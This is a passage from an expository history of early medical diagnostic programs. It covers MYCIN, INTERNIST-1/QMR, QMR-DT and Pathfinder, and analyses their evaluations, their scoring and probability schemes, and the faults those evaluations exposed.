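| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (80 each) | Cases approved by at least five of eight evaluators | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
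|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

Blinding kept evaluators' opinions of computers from affecting MYCIN's score. We can't tell how much difference this made, because although the score was lower than in the earlier studies, the disease, the patients and the panel had changed too. The study made MYCIN look better because it also scored people. None of the five faculty members matched MYCIN's 65 per cent, a score that would seem poor on its own.

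The results support the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, but not that it performed better. It beat the highest-scoring faculty member by two ratings out of 80. When the team rechecked the data, it found 37 inconsistent ratings among the 800. In some, an evaluator had rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in others he had rated the same treatment differently for different prescribers. The inconsistencies averaged nearly four per prescriber, more than MYCIN's lead. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the test covered the whole group, including a student who scored 30 per cent.

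The evaluators also disagreed so much that nobody could have scored very high. Pairs of evaluators judging the same prescription agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. The panel approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5 per cent, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected penicillin alone. MYCIN's prescription therefore didn't get a majority, even though half the panel had chosen it too. When specialists are divided like this and won't accept each other's choices, any prescription will lose some votes.

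The team later treated the evaluators' own recommendations as extra entries and scored them by the other evaluators' ratings. These recommendations averaged 70 per cent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The evaluators may have had an advantage, because nothing prevented them from looking at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, the result suggests that the original target of 90 per cent was unrealistic.

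### Why ten cases say little about rare errors

The count of missed pathogens depends less on opinion, since the doctors eventually learned which organism each patient had. MYCIN's treatment would have worked against the organism in all ten cases. The same was true of the treatments chosen by three faculty members and of the treatment actually given. The other prescribers missed the pathogen seven times in total, and five of those misses involved a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. If the study had included a different patient instead, the specialists might have looked almost as reliable as MYCIN.

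This measure also favors prescribing many drugs at once. The treating physicians missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators preferred a broader treatment. Three cases are too few to establish that MYCIN tended to treat too narrowly, but such a tendency would eventually cause it to miss a dangerous infection.

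The study's ten successes can only rule out miss rates above roughly 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If a program misses the pathogen in a fraction r of cases, the probability that it gets through ten independent cases without a miss is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 0.05 for r = 0.26. A program that fails one patient in four would therefore still pass a ten-case test about one time in twenty. To rule out miss rates above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the researchers would have needed about 300 cases without a miss.

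Even the 26 per cent limit assumes that the ten cases were a random sample of the patients MYCIN would see. They were chosen to be difficult, so its miss rate in ordinary practice might have been lower. All ten patients also had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show how often MYCIN would recommend treatment for someone who didn't have it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the study's main limitation was its small number of cases. They could hardly have given each evaluator more cases, since each already had ten complicated histories to study and 100 prescriptions to rate. They added that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but gave no error rate for them.

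### What the rules left out

With so few test cases, an examiner would want to learn as much as possible from the rules. William Clancey, a member of the project, found this difficult when he tried to use them to teach medical students. His teaching program, GUIDON, could show students every rule MYCIN had applied, but it couldn't explain why the rules were right or why MYCIN applied them in that order. Clancey (1983) argued in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rules did not contain this information.

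His best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it. MYCIN could not reason this way, and someone reading the rule would not learn that an exception might be justified.

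Other rules could mislead a reader. One concludes that pneumococcus or *E. coli* may be the cause of a patient's bacterial meningitis if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Its author included the age limit so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child drinks, and put it before the alcohol clause because MYCIN checked clauses in order. A reader could mistake it for a medical claim that alcoholism matters only in adults. The age limit also meant that the rule could never apply to a 16-year-old who drank heavily.

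The order of the clauses also set MYCIN's diagnostic strategy. The program established that the patient had meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This is a sensible strategy, but it was not written out in the program where someone could read and question it. The order in which MYCIN tried competing rules usually had no medical meaning, because it followed the order in which the team had entered them, and a reader could not tell which kind of order was deliberate.

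When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the clauses were for. An outside examiner would have had the same difficulty and might not have been able to reach the authors.

Some rules did come with a reason. One in the sample consultation uses the patient's race as evidence against the fungus *Cryptococcus*. Below the rule, MYCIN printed its author's name, a journal reference and the justification that dark-skinned people are more susceptible to meningitis from a different fungus, *Coccidioides*. The author presumably reasoned that *Cryptococcus* is less likely if *Coccidioides* is more likely, but the note omits this step. An examiner could at least see that the program used race, look up the article and challenge the inference.

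It is unclear how much justification a rule should contain. Clancey found that specialists often couldn't explain rules they trusted, and that every explanation could be taken further, down to the chemistry of how a drug binds to bone. He also accepted that MYCIN performed well without such explanations. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later wrote that explanations record why somebody wrote a rule, which helps later readers interpret and improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

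### What the certainty factors concealed

MYCIN's certainty factors were less precise than a number such as 0.5 suggests, because they mixed several things together. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, discusses a rule that suggests treating patients with burns for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* but leaves out other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The factor therefore combines how likely the infection is with how bad it would be to miss it, and a reader can't separate the two. A specialist who thought the number too high might disagree about how common the infection is or about how much risk to accept.

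In 1979 Clancey and his colleague Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rounding them all to coarser scales and rerunning the ten meningitis cases. With five intervals, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with a changed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
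| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

This sensitivity analysis suggested that the content of the rules mattered more than the precise factors. The treatments were stable partly because one drug often works against many bacteria, so MYCIN could list the wrong organisms and still recommend the same treatment. A program that had to name a single diagnosis would not have had this margin for error. The analysis also covered only ten cases, so finding no changed treatments is as weak a result as finding no missed pathogens.

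The experiment also left the combining formula in place, so it could not test the formula's assumptions. David Heckerman worked out those assumptions in 1986 in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. He first found a flaw in the designers' published definition of certainty factors. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, one finding supports it with a factor of 0.7, and another counts against it with a factor of −0.5. Under the definition, the final probability is 0.41 if the favourable finding is considered first and 0.76 if the unfavourable one is. The order should not matter, and in MYCIN's formula it didn't, so the formula and the published definition could not both be right.

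Heckerman then looked for a meaning that would fit the formula. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a later overview, he explains that a positive certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis against its negation. A factor of 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 2, and 0.9 to a ratio of 10. MYCIN's formula combines the two factors into 0.95, which corresponds to a ratio of 20. The formula therefore multiplies likelihood ratios, as simple Bayes does.

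The formula therefore has the same weakness. In the *E. coli* example, it assumes that catching an infection in hospital and having few white blood cells are independent, both among patients with *E. coli* meningitis and among those without it. That is doubtful, because patients whose treatment has lowered their white cells are likely to spend more time in hospital. If the two findings tend to occur together, 0.93 is too high.

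MYCIN's formula, unlike simple Bayes, requires findings to be independent among all patients without the disease. Those patients usually have a mixture of other diseases, which can make the findings dependent. Suppose the possible diseases are A, B and C, and the patients without A are half B and half C. Two findings each occur in 80 per cent of patients with B and 20 per cent of those with C, independently within each disease. Among patients without A, each finding then occurs in 50 per cent, so MYCIN's formula implies that both occur together in 25 per cent. The true figure is 34 per cent, the average of 64 per cent for B and 4 per cent for C. If each finding also occurs in 80 per cent of patients with A, the correct combined certainty factor in favour of A is 0.47, but MYCIN's formula gives 0.61.

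Edward Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later joined Heckerman in describing their limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. But the team had known about some of the problems since the mid-1970s. Shortliffe proposed five alternatives in an internal memo in January 1976. The team adopted none of them, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was performing so well.

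MYCIN's performance is compatible with Heckerman's criticism. Its chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program combined certainty factors for only a few important questions. The same formula could cause more errors in a field where many related findings bear on one diagnosis. Heckerman later compared the formula with other methods on lymph-node cases.

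An examiner who read the rules one at a time could easily miss the assumption, as Clancey did. In a memo of March 1976, he invented three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A cloudy sky and a forecast with a 20 per cent chance of rain each counted slightly in favour of rain (0.1), and summer counted strongly against it (−0.9). Each rule seemed reasonable to him. But when all three applied, the formula used at the time gave −0.71, a confident prediction of dry weather, while his own judgment was 0.5 in favour of rain. No single rule could express that clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence of rain in a Californian summer than in winter.

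Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". He then found the requirement of independence in Shortliffe's thesis, which he had already read several times.

### Using the rules to find a fault

MYCIN's rules were more useful once somebody knew an answer was wrong. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, demonstrated this with TEIRESIAS, a program that helped specialists correct MYCIN without programming. In the demonstration, MYCIN named *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause of a blood infection, and the specialist disagreed.

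TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible. The specialist thought the rule was correct but said it should not have applied to this patient, because it required that the organism's family be unknown, and MYCIN should have been able to work out that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have led to this conclusion and marked the clause on which each had failed. The specialist judged that both had failed for good reason, so a rule had to be missing. He typed in a new rule in ordinary English and corrected TEIRESIAS's first interpretation of it.

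A doctor could do all this because the program's reasoning consisted of statements about medicine. But the demonstration was easier than a real investigation. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so he knew that one new rule would repair it. The specialist also started from a conclusion he knew to be wrong. If he had shared MYCIN's mistake, or if the case had never come up, the display would not have alerted him.

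Adding a rule could also create new problems. In the team's 1976 messages, Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the existing ones. Victor Yu, who wrote most of the meningitis rules, replied that adding rules to MYCIN was easy but justifying and analysing them was difficult, especially once the program had started to recommend the wrong treatment.

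## INTERNIST-1 and its rebuilding as a belief network

MYCIN's builders struggled to foresee what a new rule would do in a program that covered only two kinds of infection. During the same years, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople, at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to build a program for all of internal medicine. By 1982, INTERNIST-1 contained profiles of more than 500 diseases. Researchers at Stanford later converted those profiles into a belief network called QMR-DT, so we can see which faults disappeared and which remained when probabilities replaced a scoring scheme.

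Pople and Myers first tried to make the computer reason from the causes of disease. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that they gave this up after about a year because the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. They replaced the causal model with a much simpler one that listed the findings that occur in each disease.

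### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

To write a disease profile, a contributor typically read 50 to 250 journal articles and listed a finding only if two separate groups had reported it. The average profile had 85 findings, each with two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, which did not depend on the disease and rated how much the finding needed an explanation in any patient. The frequencies came from published cases, but the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians.

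Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, give the points for each value:

| Value | Evoking strength: finding present and in the profile | Frequency: finding in the profile but absent | Import: finding present but not in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
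| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The profile for alcoholic hepatitis shows how the scoring works. Suppose a patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (2), raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood (2) and bilirubin in the urine (2). Bilirubin is the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. The four findings add 4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 34 points. A history of alcoholism has a frequency of 4 in this disease, and the patient has none, so the program subtracts 15 points. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that the profile doesn't list, the program subtracts another 10, leaving 9. The program also adds a bonus of 20 to 100 points to a disease linked to one it has already diagnosed.

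A score of 9 does not correspond to any probability. The program used scores only to compare diseases, so it needed a way to choose which ones to compare.

### Which diseases compete

The Leeds program assumed that every patient had exactly one of seven diseases. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, argued that such programs leave the hardest step to the doctor, who must already know which diseases to choose between. Doctors need help most when they don't know this, for example because two diseases together produce a confusing mixture of findings. Treating those two diseases as competing diagnoses would be a mistake, since the patient has both.

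INTERNIST-1 used one rule to decide whether two diseases compete or the patient may have both. They compete if every finding that one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and chest pain. Disease A explains the jaundice and the dark urine, disease B explains only the jaundice, and disease C explains only the chest pain. A and B compete, because adding B to A explains nothing more. The patient may have both A and C, because together they explain all three findings.

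The program took the disease with the highest score and compared it with its competitors. It accepted the leading disease if its score was at least 90 points ahead, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the lead was smaller, the program asked questions to widen it. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain and repeated the process with the rest, until only unimportant findings remained. If it ran out of useful questions first, it listed the candidates without choosing.

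A reader can find weaknesses in these steps without running a case. Because only the gap matters, the program would immediately accept a low-scoring leading disease if it had no competitors. It also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later findings contradicted it. But a reader can't tell from the steps how often these weaknesses would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### Nineteen case conferences

Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on cases from clinicopathological conferences, teaching exercises in which a doctor called the discussant reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals what the patient had. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the conferences of the Massachusetts General Hospital. The published cases include detailed findings and a reference standard that usually rests on examined tissue, and researchers have since used them to test language models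 too.

The team reviewed the first 42 cases of 1969, a year it had never used in developing the program. It excluded every case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, which left 19. INTERNIST-1 received only the findings available to the discussant, and nobody changed the knowledge base during the test. A diagnosis counted as correct if the program or doctor stated it definitely or put it first in an unresolved list.

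| Major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first in an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses stated definitely | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses first in an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 did nearly as well as the hospital's clinicians and clearly worse than the discussants. The difference between the program and the clinicians is too small to rely on, because the 43 diagnoses came from only 19 patients, and one or two different patients could have erased it. The discussants gave the largest number of wrong definite diagnoses, partly because they gave definite diagnoses more often. In four of the five situations where INTERNIST-1 gave a wrong definite diagnosis, the discussants had also made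 a wrong diagnosis.

The program also had an easier task in this comparison than it would have had working independently. Doctors had already examined the patients and decided which tests to order, and the relevant findings were collected in the published account. A person translated that account into the program's vocabulary of about 3,550 terms.

Miller and colleagues wrote that they wanted only a rough estimate of the program's ability and a list of its weaknesses, and that case conferences should not serve to validate a program for clinical use. Hospitals select cases for these conferences because they are difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would perform on ordinary patients.

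### Tracing the errors

Every step in INTERNIST-1 had a name, which made it possible to list the program's weaknesses. Miller and colleagues sorted its mistakes into eight types, four in the knowledge base and four in the program itself. The most common type, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease after accepting a diagnosis.

In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and used it to explain the patient's low potassium. This reversed cause and effect, because low potassium makes hepatic encephalopathy more likely. The program should have looked for something else that was lowering the potassium. The paper traces the mistake to the disease profiles, which mixed factors that lead to a disease with findings that result from it. Since low potassium was in the profile for hepatic encephalopathy, the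 program treated it as explained.

A second fault was that INTERNIST-1 counted related findings separately. People with raised conjugated bilirubin in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too, so the second finding adds little once the doctor knows the first. Yet in the hepatitis example the program gives each one 10 points, and the total of 20 is what a single finding earns when the disease is its most common cause. This is the same double counting as in the flinching example, although INTERNIST-1 did not use Bayes' theorem. Miller and colleagues observed that this error made the program favour the most common explanation too strongly.

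Other errors came from things the vocabulary could not express. In another case, the program could not determine whether a mass pressing on the stomach came from the pancreas or the liver, and misdiagnosed pancreatitis as liver cancer. It also could not record the order in which findings appeared, and twice it went wrong because it did not register how severe something was.

The readable structure made it easier to find the cause of each mistake, but only after the pathologist's answer had shown that there was one. The low potassium entry had been in the profile all along and correctly recorded which findings occur together. It caused a mistake only when the program used it as an explanation.

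These faults were also hard to repair, even once their cause was known. To stop counting bilirubin twice, INTERNIST-1's developers proposed an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", which would explain both findings and earn points once. To handle low potassium correctly, they would have had to separate causes from effects in every profile. Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, that could use such causal knowledge. Miller recalls that Myers, who had already put about ten years of work into the existing profiles, remarked that he did not have another hundred years of work left to rebuild them.

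Whenever INTERNIST-1 missed a well-documented diagnosis, Myers examined the knowledge base for the cause, but he changed a profile only if published evidence supported the change. This rule kept the team from adjusting numbers just to get one case right. Over two decades the project analysed about 2,000 cases and stored them for reuse. The first test of each new profile was weaker, because Myers built a "classic" case from the findings prominent in textbooks. A profile drawn from the medical literature should pass such a test even if the literature describes real patients badly.

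Miller and colleagues judged INTERNIST-1 too unreliable for clinical use. It attributed findings to the wrong causes and could not form an overall picture of a patient with several connected illnesses. They also wanted a prospective trial comparing it with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to patients. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, which would have limited the program's use even if its advice had been better.

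### The same knowledge as probabilities

Myers and Miller kept the knowledge base and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a version for personal computers that later became a commercial product. The Stanford researchers, with Greg Cooper at Pittsburgh, then asked whether probabilities could replace QMR's scores. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) describe the resulting network in the first part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, and Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) test it in the second.

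QMR-DT has an upper layer of 534 diseases and a lower layer of 4,040 findings, with 40,740 arrows from diseases to the findings they can cause. Unlike the Leeds program, it allows a patient to have any number of diseases. Miller supplied a range of probabilities for each frequency value, and the team used the midpoints: 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. They estimated how common each disease was from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984.

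The network did not use the evoking strengths. Bayes' theorem takes over their role.

An average finding in this network has about ten possible causes, so its full table would have 1,024 rows. The team used a noisy-OR instead, with one extra number called the leak:

P(finding present | diseases 1 to k present) = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ is the probability that disease 1 produces the finding when it is the only disease present. L, the leak, is the probability that the finding appears when none of the network's diseases is present, because of a false test result or a disease the network doesn't include. The formula multiplies the probabilities that each cause fails to produce the finding, which gives the probability that the finding is absent, then subtracts that from 1.

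For example, colon cancer and diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel, can both cause blood in the stool. Suppose, using invented figures, that cancer causes it with probability 0.5, diverticulitis causes it with probability 0.2, and the leak is 0.01.

| Diseases present | Calculation | Probability of blood in the stool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Diverticulitis | 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 | 0.208 |
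| Colon cancer | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Both | 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.604 |

The network can then be used to infer the causes of the blood. If one patient in 500 has the cancer and one in 100 has diverticulitis, finding blood raises the probability of cancer from 0.2 to 7.8 per cent. If the doctor then learns that the patient has diverticulitis, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent, an effect called explaining away. It stays above the original 0.2 per cent because the cancer might still have contributed to the bleeding. Once INTERNIST-1 had accepted diverticulitis, it would no longer have counted the blood as evidence for cancer.

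The noisy-OR assumes that the diseases produce the finding through separate mechanisms. Shwe and colleagues considered this reasonable for colon cancer and diverticulitis, which damage the bowel lining in different ways. They considered it less accurate for two diseases that weaken the muscles by raising blood calcium.

The leak keeps a single unexplained finding from ruling out a hypothesis. Without it, a finding that no disease in the hypothesis could cause would have a probability of zero under that hypothesis, and so would the patient's findings as a whole. With a leak, the hypothesis remains possible, but the finding counts against it by an amount that depends on the leak's size.

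The team estimated the leaks from the old import scores. One member, a physician, judged how often each of 44 findings would result from a significant disease. The average judgment rose from 39 per cent of occurrences at import 1 to 92 per cent at import 5. If the diseases in the network produce a finding in 1 per cent of patients, these percentages imply a leak of about 0.016 at import 1 and 0.0009 at import 5. The import score accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in the physician's judgments, so thousands of leaks depended on a rough conversion of one person's opinions.

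Probabilities replaced the arbitrary points, but several old faults remained. The network had no arrows between findings and no intermediate states, so it would still count related findings as separate evidence. It also treated every finding except age and sex as an effect of disease, so an arrow ran from heart attack to a history of smoking. The same kind of reversal had caused INTERNIST-1's error about low potassium. Shwe and colleagues knew about these problems and drew the correct structures beside the simplified ones. They intended to test the simple network first, then fix the assumptions that mattered most.

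### Testing QMR-DT

The network was too large for an exact calculation because 534 diseases, each present or absent, have 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a machine performing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them one by one. They instead used a simulation that drew 40,000 combinations of diseases for each patient and gave more weight to those that predicted the patient's findings well.

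The team started with 62 test cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, which published them to teach practising doctors. It dropped 15 because their diagnoses were not in QMR, and six more because theirs were not in INTERNIST-1's older knowledge base, on which the network was built. It then removed three cases with several diagnoses and used 15 for development. That left 23 cases that were new to all the programs.

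Middleton and colleagues compared QMR and QMR-DT by the rank each gave to the correct diagnosis. They also ran a simpler version of the network that assumed the patient had only one disease.

| Rank of the correct diagnosis, 23 cases | QMR | QMR-DT | One-disease version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

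The ranks given by QMR and QMR-DT did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate, because they gave different ranks in only 11 cases and the test could have detected only a large difference. The comparison does show that the researchers could convert a knowledge base that had taken more than 20 person-years to build into a belief network and still get a usable ranking.

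The cases did not test the main advantage of QMR-DT, its ability to diagnose several diseases at once. Every patient had only one disease, so the simpler version lost nothing by assuming this and did at least as well as the full simulation. The simpler version took about 3 seconds a case, while the full simulation averaged 94 minutes. QMR took 5 to 20 seconds, although the researchers used it without the question-and-answer exchange its designers intended.

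The score also depended on exact names. One patient had coeliac disease, which damages the bowel so that it absorbs food poorly. QMR did not rank the disease and QMR-DT ranked it 103rd, but both put "malabsorption" first. Both answers counted as failures, even though a doctor who read either list would have been considering the right kind of disease.

In the most informative failure, QMR-DT ranked a patient's thyroid cancer 57th, while QMR ranked it second. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1990), in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, traced the difference to a high level of the thyroid hormone T3. In the teaching case, the patient's oral contraceptives were meant to explain the high T3, but the network had no arrow from contraceptives to T3. It ranked an inflammation of the thyroid first because that disease could explain the hormone level.

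QMR's knowledge base had no such link either, but its scoring scheme subtracted only a limited number of points from the cancer's score, and other evidence outweighed them. The omission therefore did little harm in QMR, but a great deal in the belief network. Checking that the network contained everything in the old profiles would not have revealed the problem.

In a sensitivity analysis, Middleton and colleagues set every leak to 1 in 100,000. The correct diagnosis then made the top 20 in 16 cases instead of 20, and one disease fell from first place to 352nd. The overall change in ranks was statistically significant, whereas giving every disease the same prior probability made no significant difference. The new leak value was far below the original median of about 19 in 100,000, so the test was a severe one. But the result suggests that an examiner with limited time should check the leaks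 before the hospital statistics behind the priors, even though the statistics look more important.

The answers were estimates, which the researchers checked by running the simulation twice. The two sets of probabilities usually agreed closely on the 23 teaching cases. Middleton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not agree closely on many of the longer case conferences, although a modified version of the simulation later gave reproducible results. Someone examining the original version could have verified every number in the network without knowing whether a surprising answer came from the medical knowledge or from too few simulated patients.

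### The disease that no man could have

Another teaching case, number 45, exposed an error in the hospital statistics. The patient was a man with primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands produce too much of a hormone that regulates salt. QMR-DT gave this diagnosis a probability of exactly zero in every version the team was testing except the one that assigned all diseases the same prior probability.

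The team found the cause in how it had adjusted the probability of each disease for the patient's sex. The statistics gave the total number of patients discharged with a disease, and usually the numbers of men and women. When one of these was very small, the statistics marked it as negligible and gave no figure, so the team subtracted the other sex's number from the total. For primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the statistics listed 5,000 patients, 4,000 of them women, so the team entered 1,000 men.

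For primary aldosteronism, the statistics listed 3,000 patients in total and 3,000 women, which left no men. The published figures seem to have been rounded to the nearest thousand, which could have hidden several hundred men. As a result, the network treated the disease as impossible in men.

No evidence could correct the mistake, because under Bayes' theorem a prior probability of zero stays zero whatever the findings. The program would have ruled out primary aldosteronism even in a man who had every sign of it and a laboratory test that confirmed it. Enough evidence would have overcome a prior that was much too low but above zero.

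The team replaced the zero with 1,000 men and ran the case again. The smallest number in the statistics was 2,000, so the team assumed the missing figure was between 0 and 2,000 and took the midpoint. The correction applied to this disease, but the same subtraction could have produced a false zero wherever rounding had removed a small number of patients of one sex.

The error was easy to see once somebody looked for it, because the subtraction rule was written down, both figures were 3,000, and the resulting zero was in an identifiable place. But nobody had found it by reading, even though the researchers had reviewed their matching of diseases to hospital codes for gross outliers. In the first part of the paper, they gave the lowest prior probability as 2 in 100,000, for a different disease. That figure appears to combine men and women, so a reader of the overall list would not have seen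 the zero for men.

A simple search could have found this fault. Each of the 534 diseases has one probability for men and one for women, so a computer can list every zero among the 1,068 numbers almost instantly. A doctor would then have to separate the correct zeros, such as those for ovarian disease in men, from the false ones. A neural network has no such list to search. The belief network's explicit structure was therefore an advantage here, but the team used it only after a patient's case had led them to the fault.

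The discovery was also lucky. The 23 evaluation cases covered only 20 of the network's 534 diseases, and an error in one of the other 514 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What leaving out unknown diseases does to a score

Both tests excluded patients whose disease was not in the program's knowledge base. Miller and colleagues considered such cases an unfair test. Excluding them makes sense when the purpose is to find faults in the reasoning, because their results are known in advance. But a hospital cannot exclude these patients, which is why the Leeds group had counted them as failures in 1972.

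INTERNIST-1 found 25 of 43 major diagnoses, or 58 per cent, and the clinicians found 65 per cent. The program's knowledge base included about 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program had found 58 per cent of those and none of the others, its overall score would have been between 41 and 44 per cent. The clinicians were not limited to diagnoses in the knowledge base. If they had done equally well on the excluded cases, the gap would have grown from 7 percentage points to more than 20.

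Even the lower estimate for INTERNIST-1 may be too high. A patient with one disease that the program covers and one that it doesn't has findings that the program cannot explain correctly, and it might count them as evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

The same adjustment affects the comparison between QMR and QMR-DT. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48 per cent of the evaluation cases and QMR-DT in 52 per cent. QMR covered the diagnosis in 47 of the original 62 cases and QMR-DT in 41. If the 23 evaluation cases were typical of those each program covered, QMR would have ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 36 per cent of all 62 and QMR-DT in about 34 per cent. Neither difference means much with so few cases, but the exclusions were enough to change which program scored higher.

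Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, offer an alternative to leaving such cases out. For each of 105 cases, they scored separately whether a program's knowledge base contained the diagnosis. A reader can then tell whether a program failed because its knowledge base lacked the disease or because it reasoned badly.

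The excluded cases could also have shown what the programs do when they do not include the correct diagnosis. A safe program would leave such a case unresolved rather than confidently name another disease. QMR-DT could have given every listed disease a low probability, because its probabilities did not have to add up to 100 per cent and the leak allowed for findings caused by diseases outside the network.

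The 21 dropped cases could have tested whether it would. The patient with thyroid cancer gives some reason for doubt, because the network ranked a wrong disease that explained the hormone level above the correct one, which did not.

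## Pathfinder: one expert as builder, judge and standard

Pathfinder was a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, begun in 1983 by researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California. In the same years, the builders of QMR-DT left out the links between findings, intending to fix only the omissions that proved to matter. The Pathfinder team included such links and tested whether the extra work had improved the program. Most of Pathfinder's medical knowledge came from one pathologist, Bharat Nathwani. The team also scored the program against his answers, so their evaluation, though unusually detailed, mainly measured how closely Pathfinder agreed with him.

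Diagnosing lymph-node disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope is one of the hardest parts of pathology. Heckerman and colleagues cite a review of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in which experts had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65 per cent of cases. Such mistakes can be fatal. Hodgkin's disease, one of these cancers, can look like mononucleosis, a much less serious infection. A patient whose cancer is mistaken for the infection misses early treatment, while the opposite mistake leads to unnecessary chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

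A pathologist using Pathfinder enters features of the tissue, such as whether necrosis (dead tissue) is absent, present or prominent. The program calculates a probability for each disease and suggests which feature to look at next. For each candidate feature, it calculates how much knowing the answer would improve the expected outcome for the patient, then subtracts the cost of looking. It considers one feature at a time because there are too many sequences to compare. As a result, it can overlook two features that are useful only in combination.

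### Building the network

Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and more than 100 features visible under the microscope. It assumes the patient has exactly one of the diseases. This assumption is more reasonable in lymph-node pathology than in general medicine, because two diseases in the same patient almost always appear in different nodes or in different parts of one node.

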